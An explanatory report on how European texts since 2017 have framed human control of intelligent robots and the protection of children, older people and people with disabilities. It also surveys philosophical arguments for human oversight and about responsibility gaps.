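# Human control of intelligent robots and the protection of children, older people and people with disabilities

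## What counts as a robot, as human control and as a vulnerable user?

Human control of robots is people's power to direct, correct or stop machines that sense their surroundings and act on them with some independence. Factories have long kept robots under control by putting them behind safety cages. Homes, schools, hospitals and care homes have no cages, and many of the people who meet robots there are children, older people or people with disabilities. They get about as much preparation as someone buying a vacuum cleaner, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), and the rooms they live in are messy, changing and full of unpredictable people.

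In its February 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament addressed both human control and vulnerable people in one paragraph. It called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". It also asked for special attention to the emotional bonds that may form between robots and vulnerable groups, which it listed as children, the elderly and people with disabilities. Almost every important word in that paragraph has more than one meaning, and people who disagree about robots are often using different ones.

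### Robots, chatbots and the machines in between

There is no single agreed definition of a robot. The European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one, and listed characteristics of a "smart robot" as a starting point. A smart robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it analyses those data. It adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, has "at least a minor physical support" and is not biologically alive. Learning from experience is optional, so a machine that follows fixed rules can qualify.

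The physical support distinguishes a robot from a chatbot, which is software that converses in text or speech. A chatbot can mislead or upset someone, but it cannot spill hot soup on them or block a wheelchair, and a child cannot take it to bed. Many newer robots use a chatbot to converse, so they raise concerns about the software as well as the body.

Koops, Di Carlo and colleagues (2013), in *Robotic Technologies and Fundamental Rights*, include software "bots" and remotely operated devices because they are interested in any constructed system that shows some level of agency. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a narrower definition. Its *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) requires a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. (An actuator is a motor or other device that turns energy into motion.) A soft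 toy that listens and talks but has no motors would therefore meet the Parliament's definition but not ISO's. Since a child may well grow attached to a toy that never moves, the Parliament's looser definition suits the subject better. Under that definition, a robot is a machine with a physical body that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence from direct human commands.

"Autonomy" can describe a robot or a person. The European Parliament defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world without outside control or influence, and adds that this is purely a technical matter of degree. ISO similarly defines it as the ability to perform intended tasks based on sensing and current state, without human intervention. But people who work in care use the word for a person's ability to run their own life, as does the Parliament's resolution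 a few recitals earlier. "Self-determination" is a safer term for this human sense.

The two can increase together. A robot that feeds someone who cannot lift a spoon may let that person eat in private. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) uses this example to warn that fear of dehumanised care could stop useful machines from appearing.

### The main kinds

A social robot is designed to interact with people through speech, gesture, expression or touch. An assistive robot helps a person with daily tasks, movement, therapy or care. Many robots are both, and Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch call these "socially assistive" robots, distinguishing them from physically assistive, surgical and healthcare service robots.

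Paro, a companion animal from Japan, is a furry mechanical baby seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. Care homes use it mostly with people who have dementia. Gabbo, from the American company Curio, is a soft talking toy that answers children through an AI chatbot. NAO is a plastic humanoid a little under 60 centimetres tall that teachers and researchers use in classrooms. ElliQ sits on a table in an older person's home, turns a lamp-like head towards them and starts conversations. Obi, a feeding aid, is a small robotic arm that carries food from a bowl to the mouth of a person who cannot use their own arms.

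The general-purpose humanoid for the home is the newest kind, and its best-known example is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that NEO cost $20,000, or $499 a month, and was due to reach American homes late in the year. NEO's hands can sense touch and regulate their force, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) noted that the robot still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores. By October NEO was on sale but relied on an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

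This makes NEO hard to classify. ISO lists a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device", not a robot. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the core definition but notes that a mobile robot can have remote control in addition to autonomous operation, so NEO presumably still counts as a robot. NEO also complicates the idea of human control. While the operator steers, a human is fully in control of the robot, but that human is a stranger working remotely, which is why Mielnik mentions doubts about privacy. A demand for "human control" does not specify whether the operator or the person who lives in the house should have it.

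A robot's legal and technical class can also depend on what its maker says it is for. Under ISO's vocabulary, a robot intended as medical electrical equipment is a medical robot and cannot also be a service robot, so two similar walking aids could fall into different classes. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch complain that, for reasons like this, healthcare robots often shift between medical device law and non-medical norms.

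### Approving, watching and deciding whether to use a robot at all

People use "control" for at least three arrangements. In the one usually called human-in-the-loop, a person approves each action before it happens. In human-on-the-loop, a person watches the robot work and steps in when something goes wrong. In human-in-command, a person decides whether and where to use the robot. The European Commission's page for the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists all three as ways to achieve oversight.

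Saying that a person is "in the loop" can suggest more control than the person has. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the "loop" to control engineering, where it meant a circuit in which a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives an actuator, and the path returns to its starting point. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping them informed. A daughter whose phone shows her what her father's robot is doing is in the loop in the everyday sense, but she may have no way to stop the robot.

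A better test is what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls approval a gate, because the process cannot produce a result without it, and a veto a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can only divert it. The paper locates this difference between levels five and six of an older scale of automation, although they are only one step apart. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, while at level six it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

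For example, suppose a robot carries tablets in a locked drawer from the pharmacy to a hospital bed.

Under the first arrangement, the drawer stays shut until a nurse has checked the name, drug and dose and pressed a button. If the nurse is busy, the patient gets nothing, which could be dangerous if the drug prevents seizures. Under the second, the robot finds the bed, reads the patient's wristband and opens the drawer while a nurse watches on a screen and can stop it. If the nurse looks away, the robot still delivers the tablets, even if they are the wrong ones. Under the third, a ward manager decides before the robot sets off that it will serve the surgical ward but not the dementia ward, that it will work only by day, or that the hospital won't use it at all. A patient who insists on getting tablets from a person exercises the same kind of control, if the hospital respects that choice.

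One robot can combine all three. The medicine robot might drive under supervision, open its drawer only on approval, and go only where the manager allows. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car that waits for confirmation before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any human could intervene. The medicine robot must also stop before a nurse could react if a patient steps out from behind a curtain. People can then control it only through the settings for how fast it may travel and how close it may come. Baum and Laux accept setting such limits in advance as a form of control, rather than ordinary design, if people can revise them after seeing how the machine behaves.

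None of these arrangements guarantees that anyone is paying attention. A nurse who releases two hundred drawers a shift without looking is still a gate, because no drawer opens until the nurse presses the button, but is not an overseer. For Baum and Laux, an overseer must be prepared for the task and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), similarly rejects the "symbolic gesture" and asks for active involvement that improves decisions. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Philosophers have a further standard, meaningful human control, which requires that a machine respond to relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands them.

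### Who is vulnerable, and when

Under the Parliament's paragraph, people are vulnerable because they belong to a group, such as children, older people or people with disabilities, whatever their individual circumstances. This approach comes from medical research. Langmann (2022), in *Vulnerability, ageism, and health*, traces it from the reaction after the Second World War against inhumane experiments on prisoners to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people. Later versions of the declaration describe vulnerable groups as more likely to be wronged or to suffer additional harm.

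Describing older people as vulnerable is often inaccurate. In a survey across the EU that Langmann cites, about 45 per cent of people aged 75 or over had limitations in coping with everyday life, so a majority did not. The label also harms the people it is applied to. Others begin to make decisions for them, out of kindness, and researchers leave them out of studies. Trials of Covid-19 vaccines, for example, included too few older people, though older people stood to gain most. The label also hides what each person with mental illness is able to decide, according to *Shared decision making in mental health*, and excluding them from research for their protection leaves them less protected, because researchers learn little about them.

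The group view can also obscure the rights of older and disabled people. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the right of older people to a life of dignity and independence, and the right of people with disabilities to measures that ensure their independence. Koops and colleagues infer that both groups may have strong claims to use robots, possibly with public money. If so, a rule meant to protect "the vulnerable" by keeping robots away from them would deny them technology they have a strong claim to use.

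The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna has proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers instead of a label. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells Luna's example of a woman who is vulnerable because she lives in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, not because she is a woman. She is more vulnerable if she is also poor and cannot read. People can acquire and lose layers one at a time, and a layer may do no harm until some condition, which *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* calls a "trigger", makes the risk real. Luna's *'Vulnerability', an Interesting Concept for Public Health* (2014) applies the idea to older people in middle-income Latin American countries and argues that policy can address each layer separately.

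Suppose a woman of 82 has a companion robot. Her age is a rather poor guide to her risk. It matters more that she hears badly, lives alone, knows nobody who understands the settings and has a contract that lets the manufacturer end the service. The manufacturer's bankruptcy would be a trigger. A hearing aid would remove one layer of vulnerability and a competent neighbour another, without any change in her age.

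Protection can itself add a layer of vulnerability. The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, whose scheme Langmann also explains, distinguishes the inherent vulnerability of all human beings from situational vulnerability. One form of situational vulnerability is "pathogenic", which includes cases where an attempt to make someone less vulnerable leaves them worse off. An example would be a robot that a family installs to prevent falls, but that then keeps the resident out of her own garden.

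Defining vulnerability by group is still useful in some cases. Luna's approach requires case-by-case judgement, which *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* recommends to research ethics committees because they might otherwise just tick boxes. A committee can make such judgements for one study, but a manufacturer selling ten thousand toys cannot make them for every buyer, and a law has to give that manufacturer a criterion it can check. Age works tolerably well as a criterion for small children, none of whom can read a privacy notice, but badly for people over 65.

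Langmann goes further and argues that older adults become a vulnerable group mainly because of ageism. That seems too strong for dementia, which would expose a person to a manipulative machine even in a society without prejudice. At the opposite extreme is the view that everyone is vulnerable simply by being human. This is true but unhelpful because, as *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* objects, it hides differences in what people need.

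A vulnerable user is a person at greater risk of harm from a robot because of age, disability, illness, dependence or circumstances. This risk can change from month to month, which affects how robots should be designed. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) concludes that robots for frail older people need adjustable levels of autonomy. Too much help may make a person frailer, while too little leaves them without enough support on the days when they need more.

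### What the different European texts can do

European texts on robots differ widely in legal force. The Parliament's 2017 text is a resolution, which is not binding. It was adopted under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Parliament to ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. The Commission may refuse but must give reasons. Regulations are laws that apply directly in every member state. They include the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, including many robots. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets them write the national law. A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission adopts to supplement or amend parts of an EU law, using powers granted by that law.

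A technical standard such as ISO's vocabulary is voluntary. Koops and colleagues describe technical norms as conditions for achieving a result, not duties, though these can gain legal status when courts refer to them. Under EU product law, if a manufacturer follows a standard that the Commission has formally recognised for a particular regulation, the authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Engineers on a standards committee may therefore decide how a robot's stop button has to work.

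## How did control at all times become a European demand?

In paragraph 3 of its resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament demanded both human control of robots at all times and special attention to the emotional bonds that children, the elderly and people with disabilities may form with them. The paragraph is a single sentence that begins with a further demand, that robots should complement human abilities and not replace them, and ends with a warning that attachment could have a "serious emotional or physical impact". Parliament did not explain in the paragraph how control and attachment are related.

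Paragraph 3 is also hard to reconcile with the resolution's definition of a robot's autonomy as the ability to act without outside control. If control means steering, a fully autonomous robot can never comply with paragraph 3. The two passages are compatible only if control means something weaker, such as the power to stop the robot or to decide whether to use it.

Elsewhere in the resolution, the European Parliament asked for weaker or more specific forms of control. In surgery it wanted "supervised autonomy", in which a human surgeon plans the treatment and takes the final decision to carry it out. For decisions made by algorithms it asked only that human control and verification be possible. For self-driving cars it wanted realistic figures for how quickly a driver can react to an unplanned takeover, thereby acknowledging that a person cannot regain control instantly. Much of this inconsistency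 arose because different people supplied different parts of the resolution.

### How the paragraph was put together

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, then wrote the Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, dated 31 May 2016. One recital (a numbered statement of reasons at the start of a text) warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. If people failed to prepare, this might threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation, and perhaps even the survival of the species. The draft's general principles, however, did not demand control at all times.

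Many members disliked that recital. In the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a file of the first 132 proposed changes, three liberal members asked to delete it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the prediction about machine intelligence but cut everything about control, destiny and survival. Delvaux proposed replacing "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective". The adopted recital includes Voss's cut and a version of Delvaux's change, and states only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

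The demand for control emerged as the fear behind it was disappearing. On 26 October 2016, the date on that same file, Dario Tamburrano and other members of Italy's Five Star Movement proposed amendment 161. Parltrack's *Activities of Dario TAMBURRANO related to 2015/2103(INL)*, part of an independent database of the Parliament's work, contains the amendment's text, which matches the control clause in paragraph 3 word for word.

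Amendment 161 was one of a group of proposals. Another would have had designers include real-time status indicators for users, and a third called for a "black box" that records what a robot does and the logic behind its decisions. The resolution included the black box, for advanced robots, but left out the status indicators. The indicators had more to do with control, because they might warn a carer in time to stop a robot from dropping someone, while a black box helps an investigator find out afterwards why it happened.

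The rest of paragraph 3 seems to come mostly from other committees, whose opinions appear in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The clause about complementing human abilities appears word for word in the Industry Committee's opinion. The Environment and Public Health Committee named children, the elderly and people with disabilities together and used the phrase "emotional connection".

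The final wording left out much of the earlier text. The health committee had stressed that any user may form such a connection, and elsewhere it gave lonely people as an example of those prone to attachment. It also wanted the Commission to consider how to stop robots from undermining vulnerable people's independence. The Civil Liberties Committee worried about "harmful dependence on robots" and about people, especially children, becoming isolated from reality. Tamburrano's own amendment on the subject concerned human-like machines that cause "an emotional attachment or deception".

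Paragraph 3, as adopted, does not mention loneliness, dependence or deception. More importantly, it focuses on the groups most likely to become attached to robots, whereas Tamburrano's version focused on the robots' human-like design. Manufacturers can change a robot's design but not a person's age or disability.

The committees had also proposed other versions of human control. Civil Liberties suggested a principle that a robot must "obey and be controlled by a human being", together with a ban on killing or harming people. This resembles the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The resolution treats those laws as directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. The Employment Committee wanted robots to be designed through processes that ensure human control and make their operations reversible. This version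 would probably have been the most useful to engineers, since it covers how they design robots. Paragraph 3 instead contains Tamburrano's clause, which was shorter and more absolute.

The Legal Affairs Committee approved its report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament left paragraph 3 unchanged but removed a recital about taxing the work of robots. Control at all times therefore appears to have been among the less controversial parts of the report, perhaps because nobody had calculated its cost.

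### What the charter asked of designers

The resolution's annex contains a Charter on Robotics, which consists of a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users. The charter describes control in slightly more technical terms.

The engineers' code calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". A robot should have a model of which of its actions are reversible and how to reverse them, so that a user can undo the last action or series of actions and return to a point where the work was going well, as with the undo command in a word processor. This is harder to apply to care, because although a robot can move a cup it has put on the wrong shelf, it cannot take back a tablet that someone has swallowed. If reversibility were necessary for control, nobody could control a robot that gives people food or medicine.

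A more workable interpretation is that the model should identify irreversible actions in advance, so that the robot can wait for a person's approval before taking them. The charter does not require this. It does say that designers should not deploy a robot without safeguarding the reversibility of its operation, but they could not promise that for many care tasks.

Designers should also build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", provided these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. An opt-out is different from a kill switch. In a care home, a resident who doesn't want the robot in her bedroom needs an opt-out, while a carer who sees it rolling towards the stairs needs a kill switch. A robot that loses all power while lifting someone out of bed may drop them, so a kill switch has to do something safer than cut the power. The proviso about design objectives allows for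 this, but it also lets the designer decide how much control over the robot is reasonable.

Several of the designers' duties concern honesty. Robots should be identifiable as robots when they interact with people. Designers should be able to reconstruct a robot's decisions and should make its behaviour as predictable as possible. They should also take account of the need not to "harm, injure, deceive or exploit (vulnerable) users". The brackets suggest that designers owe this duty to every user, with special concern for vulnerable ones, which is broader than the list of groups in paragraph 3. The duty is also stricter than the one to make robots identifiable, because a child may know that a toy is a robot and still believe it when it says it was lonely while she was at school.

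The charter is less clear about who should have control. One of its principles is a person's capacity to make an informed decision, free from coercion, about the terms on which they interact with a robot. That would put control with the person receiving care. But the licence for users includes instructions to respect other people's frailty and emotional needs, and to consider privacy, including by switching off video monitors during intimate procedures. These instructions make most sense for a nurse or a relative. The patient is presumably a user too, but the licence offers little help if the patient wants the camera off and the nurse wants to leave it on.

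None of this was compulsory. The code describes itself as voluntary, and nobody needed to obtain one of the model licences before building or using a robot.

### The vote and the Commission's reply

Opening statements in the plenary debate of 15 February 2017 suggest why members were content with soft rules. Michał Boni, a Polish member who had drafted the Civil Liberties Committee's opinion, called it crucial to avoid emotional dependency on robots (European Parliament, 2017). But he wanted to achieve this through awareness and ethical guidance, and said it was not the time for strong regulation. The resolution likewise called for a gradual and cautious approach that would not stifle innovation.

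The European Parliament passed the resolution the next day by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in its legislative database. The resolution became best known for suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". That suggestion concerned liability and had little to do with controlling robots.

The resolution was not binding, so its effect depended on what the Parliament asked the Commission to propose, and that request did not include control at all times. The Parliament asked for a directive on civil law rules and attached recommendations covering definitions, a register of advanced robots, liability, compulsory insurance, and access to source code after accidents. In these recommendations, it also asked the Commission to take the charter into account when proposing laws on robotics. Control at all times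 appears only in paragraph 3, where the Parliament said it considered such control essential. The Commission could therefore have accepted every recommendation without making constant human control a legal duty.

The Commission sent a formal reply, which Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310, but it never proposed the directive on robotics. Binding rules on control eventually came through general laws on AI and machinery.

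### Human-in-command

Two other European bodies took up the idea within months. In April 2017, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted Recommendation 2102 on technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights. It called for every machine, robot and AI artefact to remain under human control. It also proposed that older people and people with disabilities should be able to choose contact with a person rather than a robot when they receive care.

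That second proposal is perhaps the most useful to vulnerable people in any of these texts. It gives control to a particular person and would require a care home to have a human available. Someone can exercise the choice without understanding how the robot works. It would also be expensive, since a care home that buys a robot because it cannot find enough staff may have nobody else to send. Like the Parliament's resolution, the recommendation was not binding.

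In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, adopted an opinion on artificial intelligence. It called for a "human-in-command" approach, in which machines remain machines and people keep control of them at all times. Catelijne Muller, the opinion's rapporteur, explained that people should have technical control and should also decide whether, when and how to use AI in daily life, including whether they want machines to provide care.

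This was a more ambitious idea than a stop button. A hospital can have emergency stops on all its robots without ever having asked patients or nurses whether it should have robots. But "people" here means society, or at least an institution, so an individual may still have no say. If a town votes to put companion robots in its care homes, humans are in command of that decision even if some residents voted against it.

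In February 2019 the Parliament adopted another resolution on AI and robotics, this time mainly about industrial policy. In April the expert group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. Human-in-command was now just one of three ways to provide oversight. The experts accepted that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. They proposed instead that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

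That trade-off addresses a weakness in paragraph 3. Some robots have to act before a human can respond, as the medicine robot does when a patient steps out from behind a curtain, and requiring human control at that moment would make them more dangerous. Testing beforehand can cover situations like this, where supervision can't. But the trade-off also lets developers accept less control in exchange for other safeguards, whereas the Parliament had treated control as essential in every case.

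The guidelines also treated control and attachment separately. Their trial checklist included questions for developers about whether a system encourages people to become attached to it, and whether it makes clear that its social interaction is simulated and that it has no feelings. These questions came under the system's effects on society, well away from those on human oversight. They were more practical than anything in paragraph 3, because developers can answer them by examining the product. But a developer who answered only the oversight questions would not have to consider that a person may be unwilling to switch off a robot they love.

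### From "at any time" to "when needed"

The Parliament returned to the subject in 2020, this time with a proposed regulation attached. The draft resolution called for AI, robotics and related technologies to respect human agency and oversight and to allow "the retrieval of human control at any time". This wording is similar to the 2017 demand, but "retrieval" implies that people may not have control all the time. Read literally, the 2017 wording meant that a household robot could never be out of human control, whereas the 2020 draft would let it tidy the house by itself all afternoon, as long as someone could take over whenever they wanted.

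Members then tried to narrow the demand. Amendment 73, which Parltrack dates to 29 May 2020, limited it to high-risk technology but kept the words "at any time". A neighbouring amendment described an exhaustive list of high-risk technologies, which the Commission would review every six months if necessary and could change by delegated act. Other members wanted to replace "at any time" with "when needed".

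The Parliament included both ideas in the text it adopted on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The proposed regulation kept the phrase "at any time" but applied it to oversight, and would have required full human oversight of high-risk technologies at any time. It would also have required that people be able to regain full control when needed, including by altering or halting the technology.

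Changing "at any time" to "when needed" raises the question of who decides that there is a need. Suppose a man with early dementia wants his companion robot to be quiet at three in the morning. If he can take control at any time, he does not have to give a reason. Under "when needed", the manufacturer might argue that no need arose because the robot was working normally and reminding him to drink, and his daughter might agree. But a right to halt the robot at any time could lead him to switch off the device that would have called for help after a fall. "When needed" takes that danger into account, but it lets someone other than the user judge what the user needs.

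Limiting the duty of control to high-risk technology had a larger effect on the people named in paragraph 3. The Parliament organised its 2020 list by sectors, such as healthcare, education, employment and transport, and by particular uses within them. A robot involved in medical treatment could qualify. A talking toy for a child's bedroom or a companion robot for a lonely widower fits the list badly, although people seem most likely to become attached to these machines. In 2017 the Parliament had addressed attachment and control together for every intelligent machine, but by 2020 the duty of control depended on a classification that took little account of attachment.

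The narrower rule still had practical advantages. Nobody could have enforced control over all intelligent machines at all times, because an inspector would not have known what to check, or on which of millions of products. With a list of what the rule covers, an inspector knows which manufacturers have duties and can test whether a person can stop the machine. The proposed regulation also assigned the duty to those who develop, deploy or use the technology, whereas paragraph 3 had assigned it to nobody. The AI Act later took the same approach. People can stop a robot outside the high-risk class only if another law gives them that right or the manufacturer chose to include a switch.

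## Why should humans keep control over robots?

In 2017, the European Parliament called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", but gave no reason in paragraph 3 of its resolution. There are at least five arguments for human control, and they support different kinds of control because "at all times" can mean three things.

Human control can mean that a person continuously steers the robot or approves each of its movements, can stop or redirect it at any time, or controls its design and deployment. These three kinds of control correspond roughly to having a human in the loop, on the loop and in command, except that control over design and deployment also includes the manufacturer's choices about what the robot can do.

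### Correcting mistakes

The simplest argument for human control is that robots in homes and hospitals will make mistakes their makers did not foresee, and a person nearby will sometimes notice a mistake in time to limit the harm. Anyone who could prevent serious harm without sacrificing much should have the means to do so. People should therefore be able to stop or correct a robot while it works.

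Robots that learn can be expected to make mistakes. As Matthias pointed out in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors, because trying things out is how it improves. A machine may also seem to have learned its task when it has learned something else. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A robot that is supposed to notice when residents fall might likewise have learned to look for people lying on carpet. It would then miss a man lying on bathroom tiles, a mistake that a carer who saw it happen would notice at once.

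The premise that humans can notice mistakes in time is weaker. Matthias observes that nobody can supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast, and gives the example of the software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building. A robot that catches falling people is even harder to supervise, because a falling person reaches the floor in about a second, before a nurse could see the fall and press "approve".

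Human intervention can also make things worse. According to Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Google argued that its self-driving car should have no steering wheel because accidents were most likely when humans interfered. Similarly, a daughter who sees a robot suddenly seize her father round the chest may well press the stop button, and he will fall if the robot then lets go.

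Aircraft collision avoidance systems suggest a reasonable reply to both objections. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how these systems make an aircraft swerve when another comes dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, but they can override it, and there are policies for when they should, such as when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. Similarly, a fall-catching robot could catch the father without asking anyone, and the stop button would make it lower him gently to the floor.

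The need to correct mistakes therefore supports a standing power to intervene when a person has time to see and understand what is happening, and control through design when they don't. It gives little support to continuous human operation. Matthias notes that if every machine could have a human expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. Continuous operation also conflicts with the Parliament's definition of a robot's autonomy, while a standing power to intervene does not.

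Even steering a robot does not guarantee control over it. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who drives a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm, the technician loses the vehicle down a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible. Someone who steers a household robot over a poor video link has a milder version of the same problem.

Economic pressures may make it difficult for humans to keep the power to intervene. In *Killer Robots*, a paper about autonomous weapons, Sparrow (2007) argues that the pressures that lead armies to build them also push armies to drop human approval. A care home that buys a lifting robot because it is short of staff has a similar motive to stop paying someone to watch the robot.

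### Someone to answer for the harm

Matthias is best known for a different argument, which starts from responsibility for ordinary products. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions, written or not, transfer control from the manufacturer to the user by letting the user know what to expect.

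When a machine changes its behaviour in use, it can cause harm that nobody had enough control to be responsible for. Matthias calls this a "responsibility gap". His example is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can alter how it walks. It learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

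Matthias did not conclude that people should keep control of such machines. Giving them up was unrealistic, in his view, so morality and law would have to find some way to deal with the gap. An argument for control needs the further premise that it is unacceptable for nobody to be answerable:

1. When a robot seriously harms someone, a person should be answerable for it.
2. People are answerable only for what they could foresee and control.
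3. As robots become more autonomous, they will cause harm that nobody could foresee and control.
4. So people should either keep enough control to be answerable or not use such robots.

Sparrow defends the first premise in the case of war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers who should be put on trial. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that the system could choose wrong targets and who could not predict all of its choices. It would also be unfair to punish the commander for a decision the machine made. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves.

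Sparrow argues that it matters that someone is responsible, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He says their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

This applies only partly to care. If a robot drops a woman, her family will also want to know who decided and why, but nobody set out to harm her, and blameless accidents already happen in hospitals. Sparrow accepts that they happen in war too, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. By that standard, a care home could use a robot that very occasionally causes an accident that is nobody's fault, but not one whose accidents are usually nobody's fault because the manufacturer, the home and the nurse could not have foreseen them.

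### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think the problem is overstated. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises part of Tigard's case as a dilemma. If responsibility for a robot's action can be traced to a human, there is no gap. If it can't, and it isn't appropriate to blame the robot either, then the demand to hold someone responsible was a mistake, and there is still no gap. The second half of this argument will not satisfy anyone who agrees with Sparrow that nobody should deploy a machine that leaves the victim's family with nobody to hold responsible.

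Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that gaps may exist but points out that a robot's autonomy does not excuse people who were careless or malicious. If an engineer sends out an unpredictable autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce the risks and it injures bystanders, the engineer is to blame. A gap could arise only if everyone had taken proper care, and Königs complains that nobody has specified when that would happen. He also sees little to fear from such gaps, because careless people would still face blame and punishment, which gives people reason to take care. As for respect, he argues that a government could honour the dead in other ways, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, even if that requires autonomous weapons.

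Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone indifferent makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This seems to be mostly a dispute about words, since Königs says in a footnote that if "gap" has to mean something problematic, his claim is that there are no gaps.

Königs's point about carelessness changes how we should judge the robot dog case. If Sony neither tested how the dog behaves near toddlers nor limited its speed, it was careless, even though nobody there could have predicted the galloping. If Sony did everything it reasonably could, the injury looks more like an ordinary accident. Responsibility depends mainly on what people did before the dog reached the flat, so the argument from answerability supports control over design and deployment much more than it supports giving the parents a button.

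But Königs makes the problem easier by imagining one engineer who designs, builds and operates the vehicle. He deliberately sets aside cases in which many people each contribute a little. Care robots usually involve many contributors, such as a manufacturer, a software supplier, a hospital and a nurse. Kiener (2025) argues that when AI causes harm, many people are responsible, rather than no one. That may be true, but it is of limited use to a family if each of them blames the others.

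Another criticism is that people in this debate set too high a standard for human responsibility. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) argues that limited knowledge and control distract from the real problem, because cognitive science shows that humans have similar limits when they act without machines. If that's right, premise 2 would excuse far too many people, so it needs a lower standard, such as reasonable care.

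Danaher (2016) describes a narrower problem, a "retribution gap" in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot has caused but nobody deserves punishment. Psychological experiments suggest that the desire to punish those responsible for harm is strong and widespread. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that would make it deserve punishment, and its makers often neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. Danaher thinks this gap is harder to close than a gap in compensation, which insurance or stricter liability rules can fill. One danger is that people will pick a scapegoat. In a hospital, for example, they might well blame a nurse who happened to be nearby.

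The experiments Danaher cites suggest a reason to be careful with human-like robots, although he does not object to autonomous robots and so is not arguing for keeping control of them. In some experiments, people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous and less when it explained what it was doing. In others, people held robots more responsible the more human they looked. A company could therefore deflect blame from itself by making a robot look more human. Makers of care robots already have a reason to make them look human, since they want users to feel comfortable.

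### Tracking and tracing

Neither a hand on the controls nor a stop button guarantees control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most detailed account of what would. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it without agreeing on what it meant. To define it, they adapted a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them from going outside to rescue a neighbour fails the first condition, because they recognise a reason to act but don't respond to it. Someone who acts because of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the process is not their own.

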